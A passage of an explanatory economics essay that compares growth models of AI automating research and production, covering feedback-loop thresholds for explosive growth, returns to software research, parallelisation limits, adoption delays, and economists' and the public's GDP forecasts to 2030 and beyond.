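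Here A is TFP, and the last row assumes that AI research effort rises in proportion to it. Growth accounting supplies only the fourth row. Country 1 got its growth from a rapidly growing number of researchers, and its growth would slow once research effort depended on A alone. Country 2 got the same growth with hardly any extra researchers, and its growth would explode. Their TFP records could not be used to tell them apart, because A did not affect research effort while people did the research. Projecting 1.25 per cent growth into the future would be wrong for both countries.

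A record of research effort makes it possible to calculate λ/β by dividing TFP growth by the growth of that effort. Based on Bloom and colleagues' figures, the ratio is about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole and about 5 for chip density. The loop would therefore die out in the first case and explode in the second, but the growth accounts combine both into a single TFP figure.

### Automating production instead

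Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones compared automating production with automating research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek make the same distinction in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

If machines do all the work, output is A times capital, and capital no longer has diminishing returns because production doesn't need labour. Suppose each dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, people invest a quarter of output, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. Capital then grows by 5 per cent a year for ever, even if A stays constant. If A rises by 1.2 per cent a year, it doubles in 58 years, and by then capital is growing by 15 per cent a year.

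In this case the growth rate keeps rising, but output does not reach infinity at any date. Ord points out that most models of AI progress leave out this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but has no singularity. These models assume that the speed of progress is some power of A, and any power above one produces a singularity. If the speed were proportional to A × log A instead, A would grow as an exponential of an exponential, as output does here.

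Automating research can produce a true singularity, because A then speeds up its own growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones also showed that research need not be fully automated for this to happen. Partial automation can be enough if better ideas raise output and some of that output is invested in machines that find more ideas.

### Four loops at once

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek combine several such loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). Every loop starts and ends with effective computing power, which is the number of machines times chip quality times software efficiency. The model has four automated shares: fS for software research, fH for chip research, fA for research in the rest of the economy and fY for the production of goods. The table shows how a 1 per cent increase in effective computing power feeds through each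 loop, with λ set to 1.

| Loop | What 1 per cent more computing does | Further rise in effective computing power, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Software | fS per cent more software research | fS/βS |
| Chips | fH per cent more chip research | fH/βH |
| General research | fA per cent more research, so TFP rises by fA/βA per cent | fA/((1−α)βA) |
| Production | output rises by (1−α) × fY per cent, or fY once investment catches up | fY |

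The last two loops run through output. When output rises by 1 per cent and people keep investing the same fraction of it, they eventually have 1 per cent more machines. Dividing by 1−α applies the investment multiplier from Solow's model.

Adding the loops gives the total feedback. If it is 0.5, an extra 1 per cent of computing power brings another 0.5 per cent, then 0.25, and so on, and the total settles at 2 per cent. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Growth is therefore explosive when

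fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Capital accumulation alone is the same type of loop. Its feedback is α, or 0.35, so investment multiplies the effect of technology by only 1/0.65.

Davidson and colleagues' values are 1 for βS, 0.2 for βH and 3.1 for βA. The table assumes that AI does the same share of the work in every activity listed.

| What AI automates | Feedback if fully automated | Share at which growth becomes explosive |
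|---|---|---|
| General research only | 0.5 | never |
| Software research only | 1 | exactly at the threshold with full automation |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.5 | 13% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low because β for chips is 0.2, Bloom and colleagues' figure for transistor density. If chips had the same β as software, chip research alone would have to be fully automated, and the threshold for everything together would be 29 per cent.

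The condition also treats each automated share as a fixed exponent, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's tasks and people's tasks is 1. If σ were 0.5 instead, automating 20 per cent of chip research could never raise chip research more than 1.6-fold, however much computing power became available. Growth would accelerate only for a while.

Cunningham and colleagues show that shares of research spending can stand in for the automated shares, just as income shares stand in for the exponents in growth accounting. The thresholds therefore apply to AI's share of the research budget, but only if that share does not fall as AI gets cheaper. If AI accounted for a fifth of chip companies' research spending and kept that share while its price fell a hundredfold, that would be strong evidence for the explosive case.

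The loop through output can also run inside a single company, even if the whole economy isn't growing. An AI company with better models earns more, buys more chips and trains even better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening.

### How well anyone knows β for software

Software alone is exactly at the threshold, so the value of βS determines whether better software can sustain an explosion without new chips. Researchers estimate βS as they do in other industries, by comparing growth in research effort with growth in efficiency.

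Tadepalli lists the published estimates as returns to research, λ/β, which must exceed 1 for an explosion. Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. If λ is 1, β would be 1.2 for chess and 0.53 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision include 1, while the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, only just excludes it.

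Much of the spread comes from the basic data, especially the estimates of yearly efficiency gains, which range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The table shows the returns to research that each combination of these figures implies.

| Efficiency gain per year | Returns if research effort doubles each year | Returns if it triples each year |
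|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Whether the answer is positive or negative depends on choices that the data don't settle. If chip research is automated too, this uncertainty matters much less. For every efficiency gain in the table, with research effort tripling, the combined threshold for software and chips is between 14 and 19 per cent.

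Nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers take the rise in AI capabilities, remove the part that more training computation explains, and call the rest algorithmic progress, so it is a remainder like TFP. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this could mislead because it usually assumes that capability equals efficiency times training computation, but work by Gundlach and colleagues shows that many algorithmic advances help much more at large scale than at small scale.

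In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available computation. Suppose training computation and the quality of algorithms both rise 100-fold. The usual method credits algorithms with a 100-fold gain. But if computation then stops growing and algorithms improve another 100-fold, capability does not rise. An explosion based on software alone would therefore stall, even though the historical returns looked high enough to sustain it.

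This case is deliberately extreme. Companies may also have developed algorithms that suit large scale only because they expected to have more and more chips, and they might find other kinds if the chip supply stopped growing.

### Too many researchers at once

The condition λ > β assumes that λ stays the same however many AI researchers there are. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each change before they can choose the next.

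Trammell therefore puts a ceiling on effective research, which equals the available research effort only up to the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. He calls these tools parallelisation technology. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents on a single project. Research raises the ceiling, but that research faces the same limits as any other.

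If parallelisation technology improves as fast as research effort, the usual condition for explosive growth still applies. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. A historical ratio λ/β below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one.

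AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without any training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in the ceiling. But extra chips let a company run more experiments at once without shortening any of them. Copies of one model also share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr.

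Hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises, so Trammell proposes a test. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. Progress would flatten once extra agents mostly duplicated each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves.

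Ord reaches a similar limit with a different argument. He defines the generation time as the time one trip round the loop takes. If a company needs three months to train and test each new system before it can help build the next, only four generations fit into a year. With a fixed generation time, progress cannot reach a singularity however large the improvements are, although it can still be faster than exponential if each generation improves by a larger factor than the last. In the case where λ exceeds β by 0.4 and the first doubling takes four and a half months, the twentieth takes less than a day. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

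### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

According to Tadepalli, an explosion requires AI to improve fast enough in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the work a unit of computing power does on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Whichever improves more slowly determines whether progress accelerates.

He measures each as a return, the number of doublings that come from one doubling of cumulative research. For efficiency, a return above 1 is enough, and his central estimate is 1.07. For capability, he counts doublings of the ceiling that human tasks place on research, and his central estimate is 3.45. Each doubling of research cuts the share of tasks left to people by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling 11-fold at his σ of 0.61.

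Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from the ranges in the evidence. In 49 per cent of the draws, both returns exceeded 1. Only the capability return did in 37 per cent, only the efficiency return in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published estimates.

The speed of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, but in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. According to one of his sources, the cost of running a model at a fixed standard falls 3.2-fold a year. Another finds that algorithmic progress that works at any scale amounted to only a 2.6-fold gain over the eleven years to 2023.

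The denominator, growth in research input, is also doubtful. Tadepalli counts only staff, whose number grew about 2.4-fold a year. If research input tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume after including computers, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to 0.84, below the threshold. The calculation also does not allow for a shortage of computing power for experiments, the question that Whitfill and Wu left open.

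### Whether the loops are strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask how close AI companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue even if human labour and computing power stopped growing. They multiply three numbers, and the product must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They measure the third with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many tests. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training computation or software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives the minimum for the second number, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

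Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff later reported were accurate, productivity would have risen 9 per cent for each point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough.

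At 9 per cent a point, the total feedback is 0.56. A lasting 1 per cent rise in research effort would then eventually make software about 2.3 per cent more efficient, compared with 1 per cent without feedback. A feedback loop can therefore be important without causing explosive growth.

The conclusion depends on the estimate of efficiency progress. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would fall to 7 per cent a point, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But the 9 per cent is too high even if the fourfold gain is real, because labour is only part of research. If labour is a third of research costs, a fourfold gain raises total research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent a point, which is below even the 7 per cent threshold.

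The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be 17 per cent a point, before any allowance for labour's share. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. When Anthropic compared choices in AI research, those of Claude Mythos Preview beat those of human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

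Even a loop that passed the test might not keep passing it. AI may speed up improvement in only one part of the training process, and the other parts would then limit overall progress. Efficiency gains can also run out, since software that already runs at half its theoretical maximum can only double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, and improve much more slowly at other work. Software efficiency would then rise very quickly while productivity in laundries, hospitals and building sites barely changed.

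### What happens to the accounts

When computing power grows quickly and takes over new tasks, the income shares that growth accounting uses as weights can change a lot in a single year. Suppose capital grows by 30 per cent in a year while its share of income rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Using the old share as the weight attributes 12 points of growth to capital, and using the new one attributes 15. Statisticians average the two, which gives 13.5, but the choice of weights can change the remainder by up to 3 points, more than its usual size. The investment multiplier also becomes unstable. It is 1.54 when capital's share is 35 per cent and 10 when it is 90 per cent, and it grows without limit as the share approaches 100 per cent.

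The split between capital and technology has a deeper problem. Suppose AI does 13.3 per cent of the work in all research and production, which is exactly enough to reach the threshold in Davidson and colleagues' condition, and the number of people does not grow. If effective computing power grows by 10 per cent a year, 6.7 percentage points come from better chips, 1.3 from better software and 2.0 from more machines. Output per hour also grows by 2.0 per cent a year.

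| Growth of output per hour in the industries that use the computers | Points a year |
|---|---|
| TFP | 0.4 |
| More machines of the ordinary kind | 0.7 |
| More effective computing power in production | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.0 |

An accountant who adjusts computers and software for quality would credit capital with nearly four fifths of this growth. Correcting for the investment that technology induces raises technology's share only from about a fifth to a third. The rest is still credited to capital, even though most of that capital is better chips and software that research produced.

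Here technology and investment drive each other, whereas in Solow's model technology is the ultimate cause of growth and investment follows from it. If chip research stopped, the total feedback would fall from 1 to 0.33 and growth would fade away. If firms stopped adding machines, it would fall to 0.8 and growth would fade more slowly. Stopping general research, which accounts for less than a tenth of the feedback, would also eventually end growth.

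## How long faster research takes to raise GDP

A feedback loop strong enough to produce explosive growth can still take more than a century to do so. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, a singularity arrives in about six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks everywhere else. Growth also explodes in most cases in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, but output per person is only 4 per cent above the old trend by 2040. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, growth cannot explode, yet GDP in the extreme scenario is 32.4 per cent above its no-AI path by 2030.

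The three models share most of their equations. Each builds output from tasks that people or machines can do, has an idea production function in which researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), and lets firms add machines as output grows. The models differ in their numerical values and in what research can affect.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues | Korinek and colleagues |
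|---|---|---|---|
| σ between tasks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Speed of automation | Follows from research, fitted to the US record since 1950 | Fixed: 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | Assumed: AI does 4, 12 or 30% of people's tasks by 2030 |
| Diminishing returns (β) | 3 | 1 for software, 0.2 for chips, 3.1 for other research | 3.1, or 2.86 in the model's own units |
| Capital supply | 20% of output invested | A constant fraction of output invested | 3% more capital for each 1% rise in its rental price |
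| Does research improve the machines? | Yes | Yes | No |

### Six years or 178

Jones and Tonetti summarise their loop in one number, Φ, which plays the same role as the total feedback in the last section. A lasting 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually produces a third of a per cent more ideas. A 1 per cent increase in ideas makes people 0.5 per cent better at their tasks and machines 6.35 per cent better at theirs. After weighting by income shares and letting investment catch up, that increase in ideas raises output by about 4.2 per cent. Φ is a third of 4.2, or 1.4, and because it is above 1, growth explodes.

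For the simplest equation with this property, the time until output becomes infinite is

1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

With Φ at 1.4 and income per person growing at 1.4 per cent a year, the formula gives 178 years. The loops in Davidson and colleagues' six-year case add up to a total feedback of about 1.32, slightly weaker than Jones and Tonetti's. But the efficiency of AI software roughly triples every year, and starting from that growth rate the formula gives under three years. The full model presumably takes six because the loops through chips and factories are slower than the software loop.

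Most of the gap between six years and 178 years therefore comes from where the feedback loop starts. Software efficiency, which grows about eighty times as fast as income, drives Davidson and colleagues' loop. Jones and Tonetti's loop runs through the whole economy, so faster research must raise output before it can fund more research.

Like the explosion condition, the six-year result depends on σ being 1. At σ = 0.5, AI that did 5 per cent of chip research could raise total chip research by at most 11 per cent. Since software research on its own is exactly at the threshold for an explosion, there would be no singularity unless AI's 5 per cent share of chip research kept rising.

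Davidson and colleagues also work out how fast automation must advance to outrun such bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's equations give a simple version of the answer. If capital's share of income is stable, then

growth of output per person = other productivity growth + people's own improvement + x ÷ (1−σ)

where x is the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. In their data x has been about 1.7 per cent a year. With σ at 0.5 this contributes 3.4 points, and the other two terms subtract about 1, leaving 2.4. Growth of 10 per cent a year would need x to be about 5.5 per cent, three times its historical rate. At 20 per cent, people's remaining tasks would have to halve every six or seven years. Growth that keeps accelerating needs each halving to come sooner than the last.

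### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti's simulation starts in 2020, with income per person growing at 1.4 per cent a year. Research uses a constant share of output, so automating tasks in production also automates tasks in research. Better ideas improve machines faster than they improve people. This makes machines cheaper, so machines take over more tasks.

| | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
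| Growth of output per person, % a year | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Output per person compared with the old trend | +4% | +19% | +55% | +145% |
| The same, if AI also makes research 25% more productive | +22% | +73% | +205% | +671% |

Jones and Tonetti model three scenarios for the distant future. In the first, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In the second, people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, and growth climbs past 5 per cent a year before falling to 0.5 per cent, the rate at which people get better at the work left to them. In the third, the share of tasks left to people approaches zero without reaching it, and growth still explodes. The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so in this model, whether some jobs will always need a person hardly affects growth forecasts for this century.

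The 25 per cent boost to research matters far more, raising annual output growth by about one percentage point. Ideas normally grow by 1 per cent a year in the simulation, so the boost adds 0.25 percentage points, and each 1 per cent increase in ideas raises output by about 4.2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti chose 25 per cent as an illustration, since the main simulation already includes automated research at the pace that history suggests. The estimates of AI's effect on AI research in earlier sections suggest that 25 per cent could easily be too low for software, but they provide little evidence about research in general.

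Two of the simulation's assumptions deserve scrutiny. To match the historical data, the simulation starts with "other" productivity falling by 1.5 per cent a year, and Jones and Tonetti let this decline fade slowly to zero, so some of the acceleration is assumed. The result is also sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.6 and nothing else changed, Φ would be almost 2 and the time to infinity would fall from 178 years to about 73. If σ were 0.3, the value they prefer in the later version of their historical accounting, Φ would be 0.92 and growth would not explode. A proper recalculation would change the other parameters too, so these figures show only how close the result is to the boundary between explosive and non-explosive growth.

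### Growth by 2030 without a research boom

Korinek and colleagues consider a much shorter period and focus on the labour market. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some people in cognitive occupations have to find other work. In normal times, only about one in seven people who find a job switch between cognitive and other occupations, and displaced workers in the two larger scenarios find switching even harder. Wages in cognitive work adjust slowly, each year closing half the gap to the level at which everyone would be employed, so some people lose their jobs instead of taking a pay cut.

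| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
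| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, GDP would grow at 2 per cent a year and unemployment would be 3.8 per cent. In the extreme scenario, wages are 11.5 per cent lower in cognitive occupations than without AI and 33.6 per cent higher in other occupations. Total labour income barely changes, so nearly all of the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital.

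The scenarios take the speed of automation as an input. After subtracting new tasks, the share of work left to people shrinks by roughly 0.2 per cent a year in the modest scenario, 1.8 per cent in the substantial one and 8.6 per cent in the extreme one. Jones and Tonetti's historical figure is 1.7 per cent. The substantial scenario therefore adds AI automation at about the historical rate to the automation already under way, and the extreme scenario adds it at five times that rate. The scenarios also assume that AI cuts the cost of each task immediately, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model switching a task to machines saves nothing at first. These two assumptions explain why the extreme scenario gains eight times as much by 2030 as their main simulation does by 2040.

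Growth of 15.4 per cent could not last on these assumptions, because AI can only affect cognitive work and the scenario already has it doing nearly half of that by 2030. Once AI had spread through the rest, growth would fall back towards its old rate, so the extreme scenario amounts to a very large level effect over a few years.

### What the model does with research

Research has almost no effect on these results. The share of GDP spent on research is set in advance and rises slowly, so when GDP rises above its old path, research effort rises by the same percentage. In the extreme scenario that increase is 32 per cent by 2030, which raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 per cent a year. Most of the increase comes in the last two years, so the stock of ideas is only 0.61 per cent higher by 2030. If research effort stayed 32 per cent above its old path, the stock of ideas would eventually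 be about 10 per cent higher, but reaching that level would take decades.

In this model, more ideas make people more productive at everything but don't automate anything or make AI better. One per cent more ideas raises output by about 1 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's model. The total feedback is about 0.35, compared with 1.4 in theirs. Korinek and colleagues say their innovation effects are likely to be a lower bound, and that any gains from AI improving itself are already included in the productivity gains they assume.

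Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. Research is mostly cognitive work, so an AI that did nearly half of all cognitive work would presumably raise research effort by more than it raised GDP. If research effort were four times its normal level from the start of 2027, the paper's own equation would make ideas about 12 per cent more plentiful by 2030. That would add roughly 7 per cent to TFP, half as much again as the scenario already has. At least two of the economists who reviewed the draft objected that it may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

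The fourfold figure is generous because it is the maximum for AI that does half of all research tasks at σ = 0.5, and because it ignores delays between an idea and its use. Even so, leaving out research matters a lot in the extreme scenario but very little in the modest one, where AI does 4 per cent of tasks.

### From 13 per cent more TFP to 32 per cent more GDP

The model's TFP gain in the extreme scenario is 13.4 per cent, well under half of the GDP gain. Growth accounting can split the rest of the GDP gain between capital and labour. The table uses log points, which are close to percentages for small changes, because the contributions add up to the total in logarithms. The weights on capital and labour are the averages of their income shares with and without AI.

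| Contribution to GDP, log points | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.7 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| More capital | 0.9 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
| Fewer people in work | −0.1 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Approximation and other effects | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| GDP (parts may not add exactly) | 1.6 | 8.0 | 28.1 |

Capital contributes more than TFP in every scenario. Part of this comes from the ordinary investment multiplier and the rest from automation itself. When a firm automates a task, it needs a machine it did not need before, even if automation saves little. In the extreme scenario, capital per unit of GDP therefore rises by 18 per cent.

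This makes the GDP figures depend on how quickly firms can add machines, and Korinek and colleagues have no direct estimate of that. They assume that capital increases by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the price of renting it. That is half of a published long-run figure, but it is more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies finance on world markets and can build in a year or two.

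| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main case) | +8.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

The upper rows seem more realistic for the extreme scenario, given the amount of investment required. Without AI, the capital stock would be about 3.5 times annual GDP. Increasing it by 56 per cent would mean adding machines, buildings and computers worth nearly two years of GDP, almost all of them between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That would take extra investment of roughly half of GDP every year, whereas all current US investment in information-processing equipment and software is about 4 per cent of GDP. Even the 1 per cent row would need around a third of GDP a year. Better chips would reduce the spending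 needed, because statisticians count a faster computer as more capital, and foreign lenders could finance some of it, but neither seems likely to close a gap that large. The substantial scenario would need extra investment of about 13 per cent of GDP a year, which would be extraordinary, and the modest scenario a little over 2 per cent.

Other assumptions matter less. The GDP gain in the extreme scenario would be 36.6 per cent with perfectly flexible wages and 29.2 per cent with very rigid ones. The largest differences come from the AI inputs. The reach of AI, the share of occasions on which people use it and the saving from each use are all two and a half to three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Together they make the TFP gain about twenty times as large, and each accounts for about a third of the gap.

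### Between a discovery and its use

A discovery adds to GDP only when someone uses it. A laundry that reads about a better way to fold shirts may have to wait for a manufacturer to design and test a machine, a safety inspector to approve it and the factory to deliver it, and then it has to train its staff. The idea production function leaves out these delays because it adds each idea to A as soon as researchers find it.

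The table uses the tenfold jump in research effort from the section on research. It assumes that discoveries come into use at a steady rate after an average delay. The delays of 5 and 10 years are only illustrations.

| Years after the jump | TFP gain with no delay | Average delay of 5 years | Average delay of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 39% | 23% | 15% |
| 20 | 60% | 49% | 37% |

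A ten-year delay removes more than three fifths of the gain in TFP over the first decade, but less than two fifths over two decades. The full gain in GDP takes longer, because firms still have to build the extra capital that better technology makes worthwhile. In the earlier Solow example, that process took about thirteen years to get halfway.

AI could shorten some delays much more than others, and the delay in adoption has the most room to shrink. AI can write the software that connects a new system to a firm's records, and it can help train the staff. But managers still have to decide to change how the firm works, and they may want to see a competitor try it first. Korinek and colleagues assume that, of the occasions when AI could help, the share on which people use it will rise two- to sixfold by 2030. Language models have spread unusually fast so far, but their paper cites several studies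 of earlier technologies that spread far more slowly.

Workers' estimates suggest a further gap between what AI can do and what it will change. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The answers of people in cognitive occupations implied that AI would be able to do 71 per cent of knowledge work by 2030. But when the survey asked about their own jobs, the median answer was 27 per cent of their working hours. If the second figure is right, AI could do about 17 per cent of the economy's work, below even the 20 per cent in the modest scenario. People may underrate how easily a machine could replace them, but they also know details of their work that a short task description omits.

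Construction is harder to speed up. Anthropic's companion page suggests that faster designs and permit applications could lead to more construction projects, and so to more demand for construction workers. Planning would take less time, but the extra projects would compete for the same electricians, transformers and cranes, at least until robots can do some of the work. Korinek and colleagues leave advances in robotics out of their model, which is largely why they do not extend it beyond 2030.

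Physical tests, like the two-year drug trial mentioned earlier, take a minimum amount of time that more thinking can't reduce. AI can help firms run more tests at once, but it can't make a bridge coating age ten years in a month. Engineers might accept a shorter test, though, if they had a good simulation.

AI can speed up the paperwork in regulatory review, but faster research could also lengthen the wait for approval. If an agency can review 50 applications a year and researchers start to submit 100, the queue grows by 50 every year until the agency hires more staff, uses AI in its own reviews or lowers its standards. These are political choices, and a legislature could shorten the delay quickly or lengthen it after an accident.

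Suppose a product needs two years of design, three of testing, one of approval and four to spread through its industry. If AI cut design time by 90 per cent and halved the time to spread, but didn't shorten testing or approval, the total would fall from ten years to 6.2. In the example above, the gain after ten years would rise from 15 per cent to about 20 per cent, half of what a model without delays would give.

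### Official forecasts and expert opinion

The US Congressional Budget Office adds 0.1 percentage points a year to its projection of TFP growth because of AI. With the usual investment multiplier, this would raise GDP growth by about 0.15 points. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario has almost the same TFP gain, 0.12 points a year between 2024 and 2030.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run. Experts forecast growth of around 4 per cent in a scenario of rapid progress,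 in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

| Source | GDP growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, without AI | 2.0 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, in 2030 | 2.4 |
| Karger and colleagues, median of each group | 2.5 |
| Jones and Tonetti, in 2040, with 1% population growth | 2.8 |
| Karger and colleagues, experts, if AI progress is rapid | about 4 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, in 2030 | 5.4 |
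| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, in 2030 | 15.4 |

For rapid progress, the experts forecast about a quarter of the growth in the extreme scenario, even though the AI they consider is at least as capable, since it also does physical work. They may be allowing for the slow construction, testing and adoption that Korinek and colleagues compress into three and a half years. They may also be reluctant to forecast a growth rate that the United States has never sustained.

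Karger and colleagues then found that the experts disagreed more because of different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than because of different views about the pace of AI progress. Learning sooner how capable AI will be would therefore settle less of the dispute than many people in the field assume. Two economists who agree about AI's abilities in 2030 can still disagree about the weight in the economy of the tasks it takes over, how quickly firms will use it and how much capital they can build.

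The general public's growth forecast is also hard to reconcile with its view of AI. When Korinek and colleagues ran each respondent's answers about AI through their model, the median result was GDP growth of 5.3 per cent in 2030, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 10 per cent. When Karger and colleagues' survey asked members of the public for a growth forecast directly, the median was 2.5 per cent. The surveys questioned different people, and the model's assumption that capital is supplied quickly raises its estimate. But some respondents probably started from the growth they were used to and adjusted it too little, which is a reason not to treat agreement on 2.5 per cent as strong evidence for it.
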